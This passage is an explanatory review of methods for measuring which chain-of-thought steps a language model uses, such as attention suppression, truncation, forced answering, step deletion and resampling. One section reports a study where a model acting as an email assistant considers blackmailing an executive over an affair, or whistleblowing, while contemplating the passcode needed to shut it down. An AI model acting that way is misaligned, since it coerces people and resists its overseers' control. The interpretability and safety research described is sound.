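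The harm a mask does seems to depend on which connections it cuts. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making a model's answer depend on its written reasoning, in part by blocking the answer tokens from attending to the question. With this mask applied to Llama-3.1-8B without any finetuning, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.4% on an easy set of science questions and fell from 86.2% to 84.4% on a harder set. A model can evidently still answer accurately when a large part of the text is blocked. But the reasoning and the answer options stayed visible, and the mask affected only the few tokens of the answer, whereas suppressing an early step affects thousands of tokens.

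Huynh and colleagues masked attention in the middle layers of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as it answered questions about one image shown with five irrelevant images. Blocking the text's attention to the irrelevant images made only 5% of the previously correct answers wrong, but letting each image's tokens attend only to their own image made 57% wrong.

To check the second assumption, Bogdan and colleagues compare the suppression scores with resampling scores, which do not depend on it, and find a weak positive correlation. They ran suppression on the 20 traces from the Qwen-based DeepSeek model but did not repeat it on the Llama model. Another check would be to block sentences that contribute nothing, such as "Hmm, let's see", and treat the resulting divergence as the amount caused by disruption alone. In their labelling prompt, they also asked GPT-4o to list the earlier sentences each sentence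 depends on. Comparing those lists with the suppression matrix would test whether the matrix tracks logical connections, as they hope.

### Is the effect direct?

Bogdan and colleagues intend attention suppression to isolate a step's direct effects. Keeping the text fixed removes one indirect route, because the step can no longer act by changing which sentences come next.

A second indirect route remains, through the hidden states (the model's internal vectors) of the tokens between the blocked step and the later sentence. Suppression applies to those tokens too, so the second run computes their states without the step. If step 5 of the tank solution draws on the states of step 3, and those draw on step 1, then blocking step 1 affects step 5 even if step 5 never attends to step 1 directly. To measure only the direct connection, a researcher would block just the later sentence's attention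 to the step and reuse the stored states for the tokens in between.

| Intervention | Text in between | Hidden states in between | Effects it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only one later sentence's attention to the step | Original | Original | Direct attention |
| Block all later tokens' attention to the step (suppression) | Original | Recomputed | Direct attention and hidden states |
| Resample from the step | Rewritten | Recomputed | All routes, including new text |

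The difference between the first two rows can be very large. Huynh and colleagues studied 2,323 questions that their model answered correctly with one image but incorrectly when five irrelevant images were added. Blocking attention to the irrelevant images only from the readout token, the position from which the model produces its answer, repaired 3% of the failures. Blocking it from all text tokens, in the same nine layers, repaired 47%. Most of the interference that this mask could remove had therefore reached the answer through the states of other text tokens. Those tokens were in a prompt, not a trace the model had written, but the architecture allows the same route in both cases.

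Chains of dependence are hard to interpret because suppression gives the same kind of score to a direct link between two sentences and to an influence that passes through the hidden states of the sentences in between. In the trace about 66666, Bogdan and colleagues report peaks in the suppression matrix from sentence 12 to 43, from 43 to 65, and from 12 to 66. They describe a self-correction pattern in which the model doubts its answer of 20 bits, finds a discrepancy and then resolves it. The link from 12 to 66 could be direct, or sentence 12 could be influencing sentence 66 through the sentences in between.

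The wording of the trace supports a direct connection in this case. Sentence 12 proposes checking for "any leading zero that might affect the bit count", sentence 66 suggests that "leading zeros are not counted", and no sentence between them mentions leading zeros. The method has found a dependence across 54 sentences that a reader can verify but would miss by looking only at neighbouring sentences.

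Blocking attention works less well when the trace repeats itself. Sentences 8 and 11 both state the mistaken answer of 20 bits, and sentence 42 recalls it: "Wait, but earlier I thought it would be 20 bits". A reader would connect sentence 42 with 8 or 11, yet neither link is among the five that Bogdan and colleagues list. Their list is only a selection, so they may have left these links out. But repetition would also explain the absence, because blocking either sentence leaves 20 bits visible in the other.

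A step can still produce peaks in the matrix when a later sentence repeats it. Sentence 32 completes the sum 419,430, and sentence 33 immediately restates it. The matrix still has peaks for the effect of sentence 32 on sentences 46 and 59, where the model starts and finishes checking the conversion. A peak only means that a score is higher than its neighbours, so the restatement may have lowered these scores without removing the peaks.

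### What a mask guarantees

Whatever its effect on behaviour, a mask makes certain facts about the computation true by construction. Wang and colleagues prove one for their mask between question and answer. Let z be the question, y the answer and h the hidden states of the reasoning tokens. With the mask in place,

p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

so once the states of the reasoning are fixed, the question can make no further difference to the answer. Their proof follows the computation layer by layer. The blocked weights are exactly zero, so the question's tokens add no term to any head's output at an answer token. The other parts of each layer process every token separately and open no new route between tokens. The same holds in the next layer, and so on to the last. The argument does not depend on what the model has learned.

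The proof also applies to a reasoning step. Suppression stops every later token from attending to the step, so their states can't contain anything computed at the step's tokens, either directly or through other tokens. This is stricter than the mask in *CASE*, where the reasoning tokens have already attended to the question. Wang and colleagues state that their mask does not remove the information those tokens hold from it.

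An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that what the model can still attend to can matter a great deal. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B with their method and tested it on true-or-false questions, keeping the written reasoning but swapping the question for another. They also varied how much of the question the mask covered. The swap changed the answer in 22.6% of cases with no mask and in 65% with the whole question masked. They attribute the increase to the model's difficulty in keeping a true-or-false decision steady when the mask hides too much of the question.

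But the mask had blocked the answer from attending directly to the question, and the reasoning text was the same in both runs. Random sampling alone probably doesn't explain the changes, because two independent draws from the same distribution over two answers differ at most half the time. More likely, the new question influenced the answer through the hidden states of tokens that remained visible, including the reasoning tokens. On the two sets of science questions, the swap changed under 1% of the same model's answers, even though the answer options stayed visible and, because they come after the question, their hidden states can also hold information about it.

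The states a model computes at a step's words also depend on the text before them, so an identical sentence can hold different information in two runs. Blocking attention to the sentence removes both its words and that information. A high suppression score for "That seems correct", like high attention to it, may therefore be due to the check before it.

### When blocking changes nothing

A null result is informative if the mask blocks attention that some explanation requires. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) studied filler tokens, meaningless text such as "1 2 3 4" placed between a question and its answer. Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers without writing any reasoning. With no worked examples in the prompt, adding counting tokens raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%.

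Baherwani and colleagues used a mask to block the filler tokens from attending to anything earlier, including the question, so the model could not use those positions to work on the multiplication. Accuracy was still 60.7%, and the average gain in the log probability of the correct answer was nearly unchanged, at 0.641 with the mask and 0.630 without it. In this setting, at least, the benefit does not require such work. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may help by redistributing attention or shifting positions, which fits the softmax example, since adding tokens changes the weights on all the others.

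Their results with ten worked examples in the prompt are weaker evidence. Accuracy was 70.3% without filler and 69.8% with filler made of the digits of pi, so there was no gain for the mask to remove. Blocking attention from the filler to the examples gave 69.1%. The filler did raise the log probability of the correct answer by 0.329, with or without the mask.

They also blocked smaller regions one at a time and concluded that no single pathway accounts for the benefit. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit effects too small to measure. In the runs without worked examples, accuracy fell most, from 50.8% to 48.1%, when the filler tokens could not attend to one another. That drop is smaller than the variation in accuracy with counting filler and no mask, which ranged from 47.2% to 50.8% across the rows of the same comparison. With random-number filler, blocking the worked examples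 lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, but blocking everything earlier, including the examples, raised it by 2 points.

Redundancy in reasoning traces is a further problem, and the softmax makes it worse by shifting a blocked step's weight onto the remaining text. Suppose a later token depends on a number that appears in two earlier steps, and an attention head gives each copy a weight of 0.4 and other text 0.2. Blocking either copy raises the weight on the other to 0.67, so the total weight on the number falls only from 0.8 to 0.67. Both steps therefore look unimportant, although blocking them together would reduce the weight on the number to zero. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not yet fully handle later sentences that have several sufficient causes.

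One remedy is to block all the copies at once, but this requires deciding which sentences count as copies. In the trace about 66666, for example, the number 419,430 appears in at least six sentences. Blocking all six also removes much more text than blocking one, which makes it harder to assume that the model is still behaving normally.

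## Deleting, rewriting and cutting off the written reasoning

Researchers can also change the text of the trace instead of hiding a step from the model's attention. They cut the trace off early, delete a step or rewrite one, and measure whether the answer or the later words change. Such tests are older than reasoning models, and researchers first used them to find out whether a model uses its written reasoning at all, not which steps it uses.

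### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning traces averaged four sentences.

In one test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace off after each sentence and asked the model to answer from what remained. They recorded how often this answer differed from the one the model gave after the full trace, and averaged the rate over the length of the trace. The average was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 on a set of easy science questions. They take a low average as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already fixed.

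On easy questions, however, a low figure is hard to avoid. The model got 96% of the easy science questions right both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers could differ in at most about 8% of cases. Reasoning that influences answers also doesn't necessarily improve them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by one point, yet the figure was the second highest, at 0.26. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points but changed answers more than it did on four tasks where it helped.

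In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model wrote the rest of the trace from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but here that was 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had picked it, the researchers would have recorded no change, even though the mistake had changed the calculated result to 6%.

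An answer can also stay the same because the model corrected the mistake, which gives the same score as ignoring the step. On all eight tasks, answers changed more after a mistake (with scores of 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on the easy science questions) than after truncation. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model samples a new continuation after the mistake, and resampling can change the answer even without a mistake.

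Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to look for hidden ways a trace might help. If the exact wording carried a code that only the model could use, a paraphrase would destroy it. They had a model that couldn't see the question paraphrase the opening sentences of each trace, then let the original model continue. They left out the closing sentences because those usually state the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that overall accuracy doesn't depend on such a code, although gains and losses on individual questions could cancel out.

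They also replaced whole traces with rows of dots to test whether the extra computation alone would help, and found no gain on any task. That result may not hold for newer models, since Baherwani and colleagues found that counting tokens raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B on multiplication. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) instead replaces the trace with just three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. By that definition, a trace that influences the answer is faithful even if its text doesn't describe what led the model to that answer.

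On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without reasoning, and they found the same pattern with addition problems of varying difficulty. They also acknowledge that they could not check any of the tests against the model's real reasoning, because they had no independent knowledge of it.

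### Forced answering

Researchers can use truncation to score each step by comparing the model's answers when its reasoning is cut off just before the step and just after it. Bogdan and colleagues tried this on their 20 mathematics traces. They stopped the model after each sentence, appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of an answer box, and sampled 100 answers. A sentence's score was the KL divergence between the answers without it and with it. Calculations received the highest scores.

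This method, called forced answering, gives a plan no credit until the model has carried it out. Suppose a model solving the tank problem has to answer immediately after each step. The forced answers below are invented, and the rollout figures come from the earlier example.

| Point in the trace | Forced answers of 120 | Rollouts ending in 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 20% | 60% |
| After step 1 (180 litres remain) | 30% | 60% |
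| After step 2 (the reminder) | 35% | 95% |
| After step 3 (180 − 60 = 120) | 99% | 98% |

In the forced answers, the reminder adds 5 percentage points and the calculation adds 64. In the rollouts, the reminder adds 35 and the calculation adds 3. The reminder makes the model almost certain to do the right calculation, but the model can't do it if it has to answer immediately.

Bogdan and colleagues point out that if the answer depends on a sentence that the model always writes late, forced answers are poor everywhere before it, so they can't show which earlier sentences mattered. The trace about the binary digits of 66666 probably contains a real example. At its turning point, sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal, but it doesn't finish the conversion until sentence 32. An answer forced right after sentence 13 can't use the converted number, so the sentences in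 between would get the credit.

Forced answering measures how well the model can produce the answer from the text so far, so it is a reasonable way to find the point where the trace contains enough for the model to answer. It also needs much less computation than rollouts, because the model writes only an answer each time. With multiple-choice questions, a single forward pass gives the probability of every option.

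### Steps that appear decorative

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine forced answering with small edits to the text. Their method compares four versions of the trace up to a given step:

1. Record the answer, a, that the model gives after the full trace.
2. Cut the trace off after the step, append "The final result is", and read off the probability of a.
3. Raise or lower each number in the step by 1, 2 or 3 and read off the probability again.
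4. Do the same to the numbers in all the earlier steps, and repeat both measurements.

Let s be the step and s′ its edited version, and let C and C′ be the original and edited versions of the text before it. The score averages two effects:

necessity = P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The edited context accounts for redundancy between steps. In the tank problem, the arithmetic check in step 4 repeats numbers from the steps above it. With those steps intact, the model might answer 120 with a probability of 0.98 whether the check is right or wrong. Necessity is then zero, and deleting the check or blocking attention to it would suggest that it did nothing. But if the context is edited so that the earlier steps contain wrong numbers, a correct check might raise the probability of 120 from 0.05 to 0.40. This gives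 a sufficiency of 0.35 and a score of 0.175.

Because the score uses absolute values, a step that misleads the model counts as much as one that helps it. Zhao and colleagues want to know only whether the model uses a step.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. In the 2026 revision of the paper, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH problems are decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores are rare. When a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved harder competition problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues conclude that leading models often write steps they do not use.

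The measurements don't support such a broad conclusion, because the score has the same flaw as forced answering. The model has to answer directly after the step, so the score leaves out everything the step would have led it to write. Suppose that, early in a long solution, the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.2% whatever the step contains. The step's score is then close to zero, even if the step contains the plan that solves the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, but forced answering would tend to produce that result anyway, because the answer becomes easier to extract as the trace goes on.

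Editing numbers also has limits. In one of their examples, the model has to simplify sec x / sin x − sin x / cos x, and it arrives at cot x and then writes a check. Changing the numbers in the check moved the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, with either the original or the edited context. But "cot x" contains no numbers, so the model could still copy it from the edited context. The edit also turned the check into obvious nonsense, with a fifth power of sin x instead of a square, and a model that ignores a nonsensical check may still use a sensible one when it needs to.

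Zhao and colleagues deleted steps without numbers instead of altering them. The score therefore compares a calculation with a slightly wrong version of it, but compares a sentence like "Let me see" with its absence. For questions about everyday knowledge, they had GPT-5 write subtly wrong versions of each step, such as one in which train stations, not bookstores, sell books and periodicals. Most scores were again low, but a few were high.

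Most of the decorative steps on MATH were calculations, but this may only be because such traces contain many calculations. The labelling rules add to the number, since they count a step as a calculation if it contains digits or mathematical operators and fits no higher-priority group. A more informative comparison would be between the share of calculations that are decorative and the share of plans or checks that are.

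Zhao and colleagues tested the scores by removing steps from the traces of Nemotron3-Super-120B and having the model answer from what was left. Removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy on MATH, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The scores therefore identify text the model doesn't need when it answers from a finished trace. But a finished trace usually contains its result near the end, where scores are higher, so the test is weak evidence about whether the model could have reached that result without first writing the removed steps.

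They also finetuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%. They describe the reasoning as 66% shorter, but by their figures it fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. This is better evidence that the removed steps were dispensable, since the finetuned model had to write its own solutions. However, finetuning may also have taught it to solve problems in another way, in which case the original model could still have needed the steps it wrote.

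### Deleting one step and scoring the later words

Wei and colleagues score a step by its effect on the rest of the trace as well as on the answer. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes a piece of text and measures how much less likely the model finds the words that originally followed. It works as follows:

1. Split the prompt, the trace and the final answer into units. In the trace and the answer, the units are the passages between blank lines, merged where necessary so that neither has more than 100.
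2. Delete one unit and run the model once over what remains.
3. For every later unit, average the log probabilities of its tokens.
4. Put the deleted unit back, and repeat for each of the others.
5. Fit a linear model to the results.

For a later unit t, the linear model is

ℓₜ = γₜ + Σⱼ βⱼₜ zⱼ + error

where ℓₜ is the average log probability of the tokens in t, and zⱼ is 1 if the earlier unit j is present and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient βⱼₜ is the importance of unit j to unit t, and γₜ is a constant. Wei and colleagues call this a structural causal model, the standard term for a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes.

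With one deletion at a time, the equations have a simple solution. The full text gives one value of ℓₜ, and each deletion removes exactly one coefficient from the sum, so the model fits every measurement perfectly when

βⱼₜ = ℓₜ(full text) − ℓₜ(text without j)

The default version of AttriCoT therefore amounts to a subtraction. The linear model matters only when some runs delete several units together. A variant called AttriCoT-2x doubles the number of runs and deletes two randomly chosen units in each extra run.

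Deleting units in pairs helps when they contain redundant information. Suppose two earlier units both contain the number 180, and a later unit uses it. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the later unit's log probability by 5. The default version gives both units a score of zero. With the double deletion included, the best linear fit to the four measurements gives each a score of 2.5. This is an improvement, but a sum of separate effects can't represent the fact that one copy is enough. AttriCoT-2x will also miss most such pairs, because it tries only 100 of the 4,950 pairs in a text of 100 units.

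The method takes little compute, since 101 forward passes are enough to score every pair of units in a text of 100. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units, although each pass takes longer on a longer text.

Across four open-weight reasoning models and five sets of problems, Wei and colleagues found that a step's importance to later steps falls steeply over the first few steps and then levels off. The prompt matters most to the opening of a trace, then matters less, and then matters more again, usually past the middle. They suggest that the model returns to the question to check an answer it has found, and they plan to test this. Shared wording could explain part of the steep fall, since neighbouring steps tend to repeat symbols and phrases, and deleting one makes the exact words of the next harder to predict.

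#### Perturbation curves

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with other methods by having each rank the earlier units by their importance to a later one. They deleted the top-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on up to a fifth of the earlier units, recording each time how far the later unit's average log probability fell. Plotting the fall against the fraction deleted gives a perturbation curve, and a better ranking should produce a larger area under it. These are the areas for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

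| How the units are ranked | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT-2x | 218.6 |
| AttriCoT | 216.7 |
| KL divergence after deletion | 181.8 |
| The same, with logarithms of the divergences | 169.5 |
| Asking a related chat model, with a worked example | 153.5 |
| Asking the model itself, with a worked example | 117.8 |
| Blocking attention in one layer, with extra training | 111.4 |
| Blocking attention in one layer | 87.4 |

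AttriCoT also beat the KL method in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set, although the two performed almost equally well on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The KL method did better without logarithms for all four models on GSM8K. This fits the earlier observation that averaging logarithms can hide a dependence that shows up at a single token.

The KL method adapts Bogdan and colleagues' attention suppression. It deletes the step instead of masking attention to it, but this should make little difference, because a full mask also removes the step from everything the model computes later. The only difference is that masking leaves the positions of the later tokens unchanged. The attention method in the last two rows is much cruder. It blocks attention in a single layer and then skips most of the layers above, so its poor result isn't evidence against suppressing attention throughout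 the model.

AttriCoT has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it ranks units by the same measurement the test uses, the fall in log probability when text is removed. When only one unit is deleted, no ranking can do better than AttriCoT's, which by definition puts the unit with the largest fall first. The KL method is at a disadvantage because it responds to changes in the probabilities of all possible words, including words that never appear in the trace.

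The outcome is no longer guaranteed when several units are deleted. If units were often redundant with one another, a ranking based on single deletions could do badly on these larger deletions. AttriCoT's lead shows that its single-deletion scores predict the effect of deleting several units fairly well. Doubling the number of runs, as AttriCoT-2x does, improved the result by less than 1% on this model. A method that correctly identified the steps that change the model's final answer could still lose on this test, because a step like the reminder in the tank problem may have only a modest effect on the probability of the words that follow. A more independent test would check whether AttriCoT's top-ranked steps also change the final answers that rollouts reach.

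### Text the model would not have written

Most of these edits leave the model with off-policy text, but they do so at different points.

| Edit | Text after the edit | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace off | None, apart from a request for the answer | The immediate answer |
| Changing numbers | None, apart from a request for the answer | Probability of the original answer |
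| Inserting a mistake | The model's own continuation | The final answer |
| Deleting a step, as in AttriCoT | The original words | Probability of those words |

When a researcher cuts off a reasoning trace, the remaining text is all the model's own, and only the sudden request for an answer is unusual. After a deletion, the later text still responds to the missing passage, and this mismatch can run through thousands of tokens. Inserting a mistake adds one odd sentence, and the model can then react to it. The model may ignore the sentence because it looks out of place, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that such sentences don't matter.

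Macar and colleagues tested whether this happens in scenarios where a model, working as a company's email assistant, can threaten to reveal private information or report it to others. They inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggestions of another approach. They wrote some of these off-policy sentences by hand and took others from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. They compared them with sentences obtained by resampling. For these, they had the model continue from the chosen point several times and used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to select the continuations that expressed the intended meaning.

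The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues also looked for local effects by classifying the text within 128 characters of each insertion.

| Local effect | Handwritten sentence | Another model's | Same model's, other context | Resampled |
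|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: none | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan shift | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: none | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences at most about half as often as the others. In the blackmail scenario, though, it changed its plan almost equally often after every kind of sentence. The main difference is that it more often acknowledged a resampled sentence and then kept to its plan. This local evidence is weaker than the difference in outcomes, and it doesn't support the idea that models simply disregard off-policy text.

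A plan shift is not always an improvement. In one case, the model was thinking about the passcode needed to shut it down when the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" was inserted. The model then turned to the executive's affair and considered telling others about his behaviour. This counts as a plan shift, although the sentence was meant to discourage such a move. Opposite effects like this could cancel out in the average, which may be one reason the off-policy sentences appeared to have so little effect.

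The pattern was different on MATH problems, where the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also changed its plan most often, in 64.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a strategic one does. If so, the off-policy objection would be weaker against Zhao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, who worked mainly on mathematics and other problems with a fixed answer, than against anyone who used the same edits to study decisions.

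#### Choosing sentences may also choose contexts

Another possible reason for the larger effects of resampled sentences is where they are inserted. Resampling can produce an expression of doubt only at points where the model sometimes generates one on its own. At those points the model may already be close to changing its answer, in which case any doubtful sentence would be enough. A handwritten sentence can be inserted anywhere, including points where the answer is firmly settled.

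Suppose the outcome is still uncertain at half the positions in the reasoning, where a sentence expressing doubt lowers the blackmail rate by 40 points, and already settled at the other half, where such a sentence has no effect. Handwritten sentences of doubt are inserted at every position, so they lower the rate by 20 points on average. Resampling produces sentences of doubt only where the outcome is uncertain, so they lower the rate by 40 points on average. Resampled sentences therefore appear twice as effective, although both kinds have the same effect at any given position.

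This cannot happen if both sentences go into the same trace at the same position. A language model carries only its text forward, so a sentence has the same effect whether the model sampled it or a researcher typed it in. Any difference must come from the wording, and resampled sentences may well fit their place better. In one trace, the model had written that the executive's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." That replies to a particular idea, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything.

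Two further experiments by Macar and colleagues leave both explanations open. In the first, they inserted sentences at random positions instead of the positions that mattered most under resampling, and the results were similar. But even at a random position, a suitable resampled sentence is available only if the model writes one there. In the second, an AI agent composed sentences with the help of the model's log probabilities, and these were still less effective than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues take this to mean that a sentence has to match what the model would write, and that being probable word by word is not enough. But an agent can compose a probable-looking sentence even where the model would almost never express doubt.

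To separate the two explanations, a researcher could insert handwritten sentences only at positions where resampling had produced a suitable sentence, and compare the two effects at each position. If the gap remained, wording would be the cause. Reporting how many of the sampled continuations at each position had the intended meaning would also help, because a position where 1 in 200 expresses doubt is very different from one where half do. Where the model never expresses doubt, resampling cannot show what doubt would have changed, and the only way to find out is to insert a sentence the model would not have written.

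## Resampling the reasoning from a chosen step

In resampling, the model writes the alternative to the chosen step itself, which avoids introducing text it would not have written. If the answers differ depending on whether the original step is in place, that step changed the course of the reasoning.

### From rollouts to a score

Bogdan and colleagues score each sentence as follows:

1. Keep the question and the text before the sentence, and have the model continue from there to a final answer 100 times. In each of these rollouts, the model writes a new sentence in that position.
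2. Add the original sentence, and have the model continue another 100 times.
3. Count the answers in each batch and calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions.

They call the result resampling importance:

resampling importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

The reminder in the tank problem scores 0.56. Each batch of rollouts serves both as the "after" batch for one sentence and the "before" batch for the next, so a trace needs about 100 rollouts per sentence instead of 200.

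The formula divides by zero if an answer from the first batch never appears in the second. Suppose that of 100 rollouts without a step, 60 give the answer 120 and 40 give 100, while all 100 rollouts with the step give 120. The usual remedy is to add a small amount to every count, but the score depends heavily on that amount. Adding 0.5 gives 1.46, and adding 0.01 gives 3.01. The score is therefore least definite for steps that settle the answer completely, which are often the most interesting.

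Chance also raises the score, because KL divergence can't be negative. If a step has no effect on the answer and each batch has n rollouts spread over k fairly common answers, the average score is about (k − 1)/n. With 100 rollouts per batch, that is 0.01 for two answers and 0.05 for six.

### Forking tokens

An earlier form of this procedure works on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked whether some tokens are forks, where a different but likely token would have led to a very different outcome. They studied GPT-3.5, which can write out a solution step by step but is not a reasoning model in the current sense.

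Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one response. At every token, they listed up to ten candidates that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, substituted each one, and sampled 30 continuations from it. They used a second model to extract the final answers, then weighted each candidate's answers by its probability to get an answer distribution for every position in the response. Finally, they used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distance between this distribution and the initial one.

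They also calculated a "survival rate", the chance of generating the whole response without drawing a token that would have shifted the answer distribution by a large amount. With two possible answers, a large amount means about 42 percentage points. To calculate the rate, they added up the probabilities of all such candidate tokens at each position in the response.

| Task | Responses with a sudden change | Mean survival rate |
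|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Finishing a story | 7% | 0.27 |

One factual question required the name of an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The most common answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until GPT-3.5 began the name with "Mia" in its first reasoning step. After that, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other forks were harder to anticipate. In a question about electricity use, the most common answer depended on whether the model next wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

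The sudden changes are better evidence than the survival rates. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the product of the hazards from one, which would give a survival rate close to 1 for almost any response. The reported rates make sense only if Bigelow and colleagues used the standard formula, which multiplies the chances of surviving each token. They also report weighting each continuation by its probability, although sampling already favours probable continuations. Long texts differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so a few of the 30 continuations could dominate the estimate. The extra noise would lower the survival rates, because any large apparent difference counts as a fork.

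The results may not carry over to reasoning models, which often go back and correct themselves. GPT-3.5 never returned to the actress's date of birth, but a reasoning model might have checked it, and then the token "Mia" would have mattered less.

### Replacements with a different meaning

A token-level study can easily compare the original token with its alternatives, because two tokens are either the same or different. A replacement sentence, however, often repeats the original's meaning in other words. If the model replaces the original reminder with "Remember, it's a third of what remains", the rollout provides little evidence about what would happen without a reminder.

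Bogdan and colleagues therefore use a filter. They embed the original sentence and its replacement with a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median over all the pairs of original and resampled sentences in their data. Counterfactual importance uses only those replacements:

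counterfactual importance = KL(answers when the replacement is different ‖ answers with the original sentence)

In the tank problem, suppose 40 of the 100 rollouts started before the reminder begin with an equivalent reminder. Of those 40, 38 end in 120, but only 22 of the other 60 do. The filter keeps only those 60, so the comparison with 95% uses 37% instead of 60%, and the score rises from 0.56 to 1.26.

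Du and colleagues derive a general rule for this effect. Let Q be the chance of reaching a chosen answer with the step in place, M the average chance over all the other steps the model might have written, and π the probability that the model writes this step. The chance before the step is V = πQ + (1 − π)M, so

Q − M = (Q − V) / (1 − π)

The filtered difference is the unfiltered difference divided by 1 − π, the probability that the model writes something else. In the tank problem, 0.35/0.6 gives 0.58, the gap between 37% and 95%. No exact equation holds for KL divergence, but if similar sentences lead to the same answers, unfiltered importance is at most (1 − π) times filtered importance. A high π therefore makes the unfiltered score smaller, which contradicts Bogdan and colleagues' statement that this score may overestimate sentences the model keeps reproducing.

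#### When few replacements are left

The equation also shows that the filter becomes unreliable as π approaches 1, because the filtered score then divides one very small number by another. Suppose 97 of 100 rollouts repeat step 1's calculation that 180 litres remain, and one of the other three ends in 120. The filtered comparison is then between 33% and 60%, and the 33% comes from only three rollouts. The upward bias also grows. With ten replacements on one side, 100 rollouts on the other and two possible answers, a step that has no effect scores about 0.055 on average, over five times the figure for two full batches. This is Du and colleagues' main objection to the filter.

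Adding rollouts would reduce the noise but not change what the score describes. The three unusual rollouts might contain a misread problem, an arithmetic slip and a solution by fractions. Counterfactual importance then measures what happens when the model does something it almost never does. That is worth measuring, and for a step the argument needs, it may be closer to what people mean by "necessary". But it doesn't measure whether the step changed what was likely to happen, and a ranking by counterfactual importance mixes scores based on common alternatives with scores based on rare ones.

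#### Similarity is not meaning

Embedding similarity is a rough guide to whether two sentences play the same role in the reasoning. "A third of 180 is 60" and "A third of 240 is 80" differ only in their numbers, so an embedding model will probably place them close together, even though they lead to different answers. Two very different wordings of one idea may also fall below the similarity threshold.

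Using the median as the threshold also means that half the replacements in the whole data set count as "different", however often the model really changed direction. If a model mostly repeated itself, the median similarity would be higher, and slight rewordings would count as different. Macar and colleagues use the same formula with another embedding model, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Bogdan and colleagues.

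Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sentences by function. They found that sentences stating a plan or expressing doubt had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, and found the same in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Statements of the final answer scored lowest. The upward bias from small samples can't explain this pattern. Calculations have fewer replacements that differ from the original sentence than plans and expressions of doubt do, so the bias should have raised their scores.

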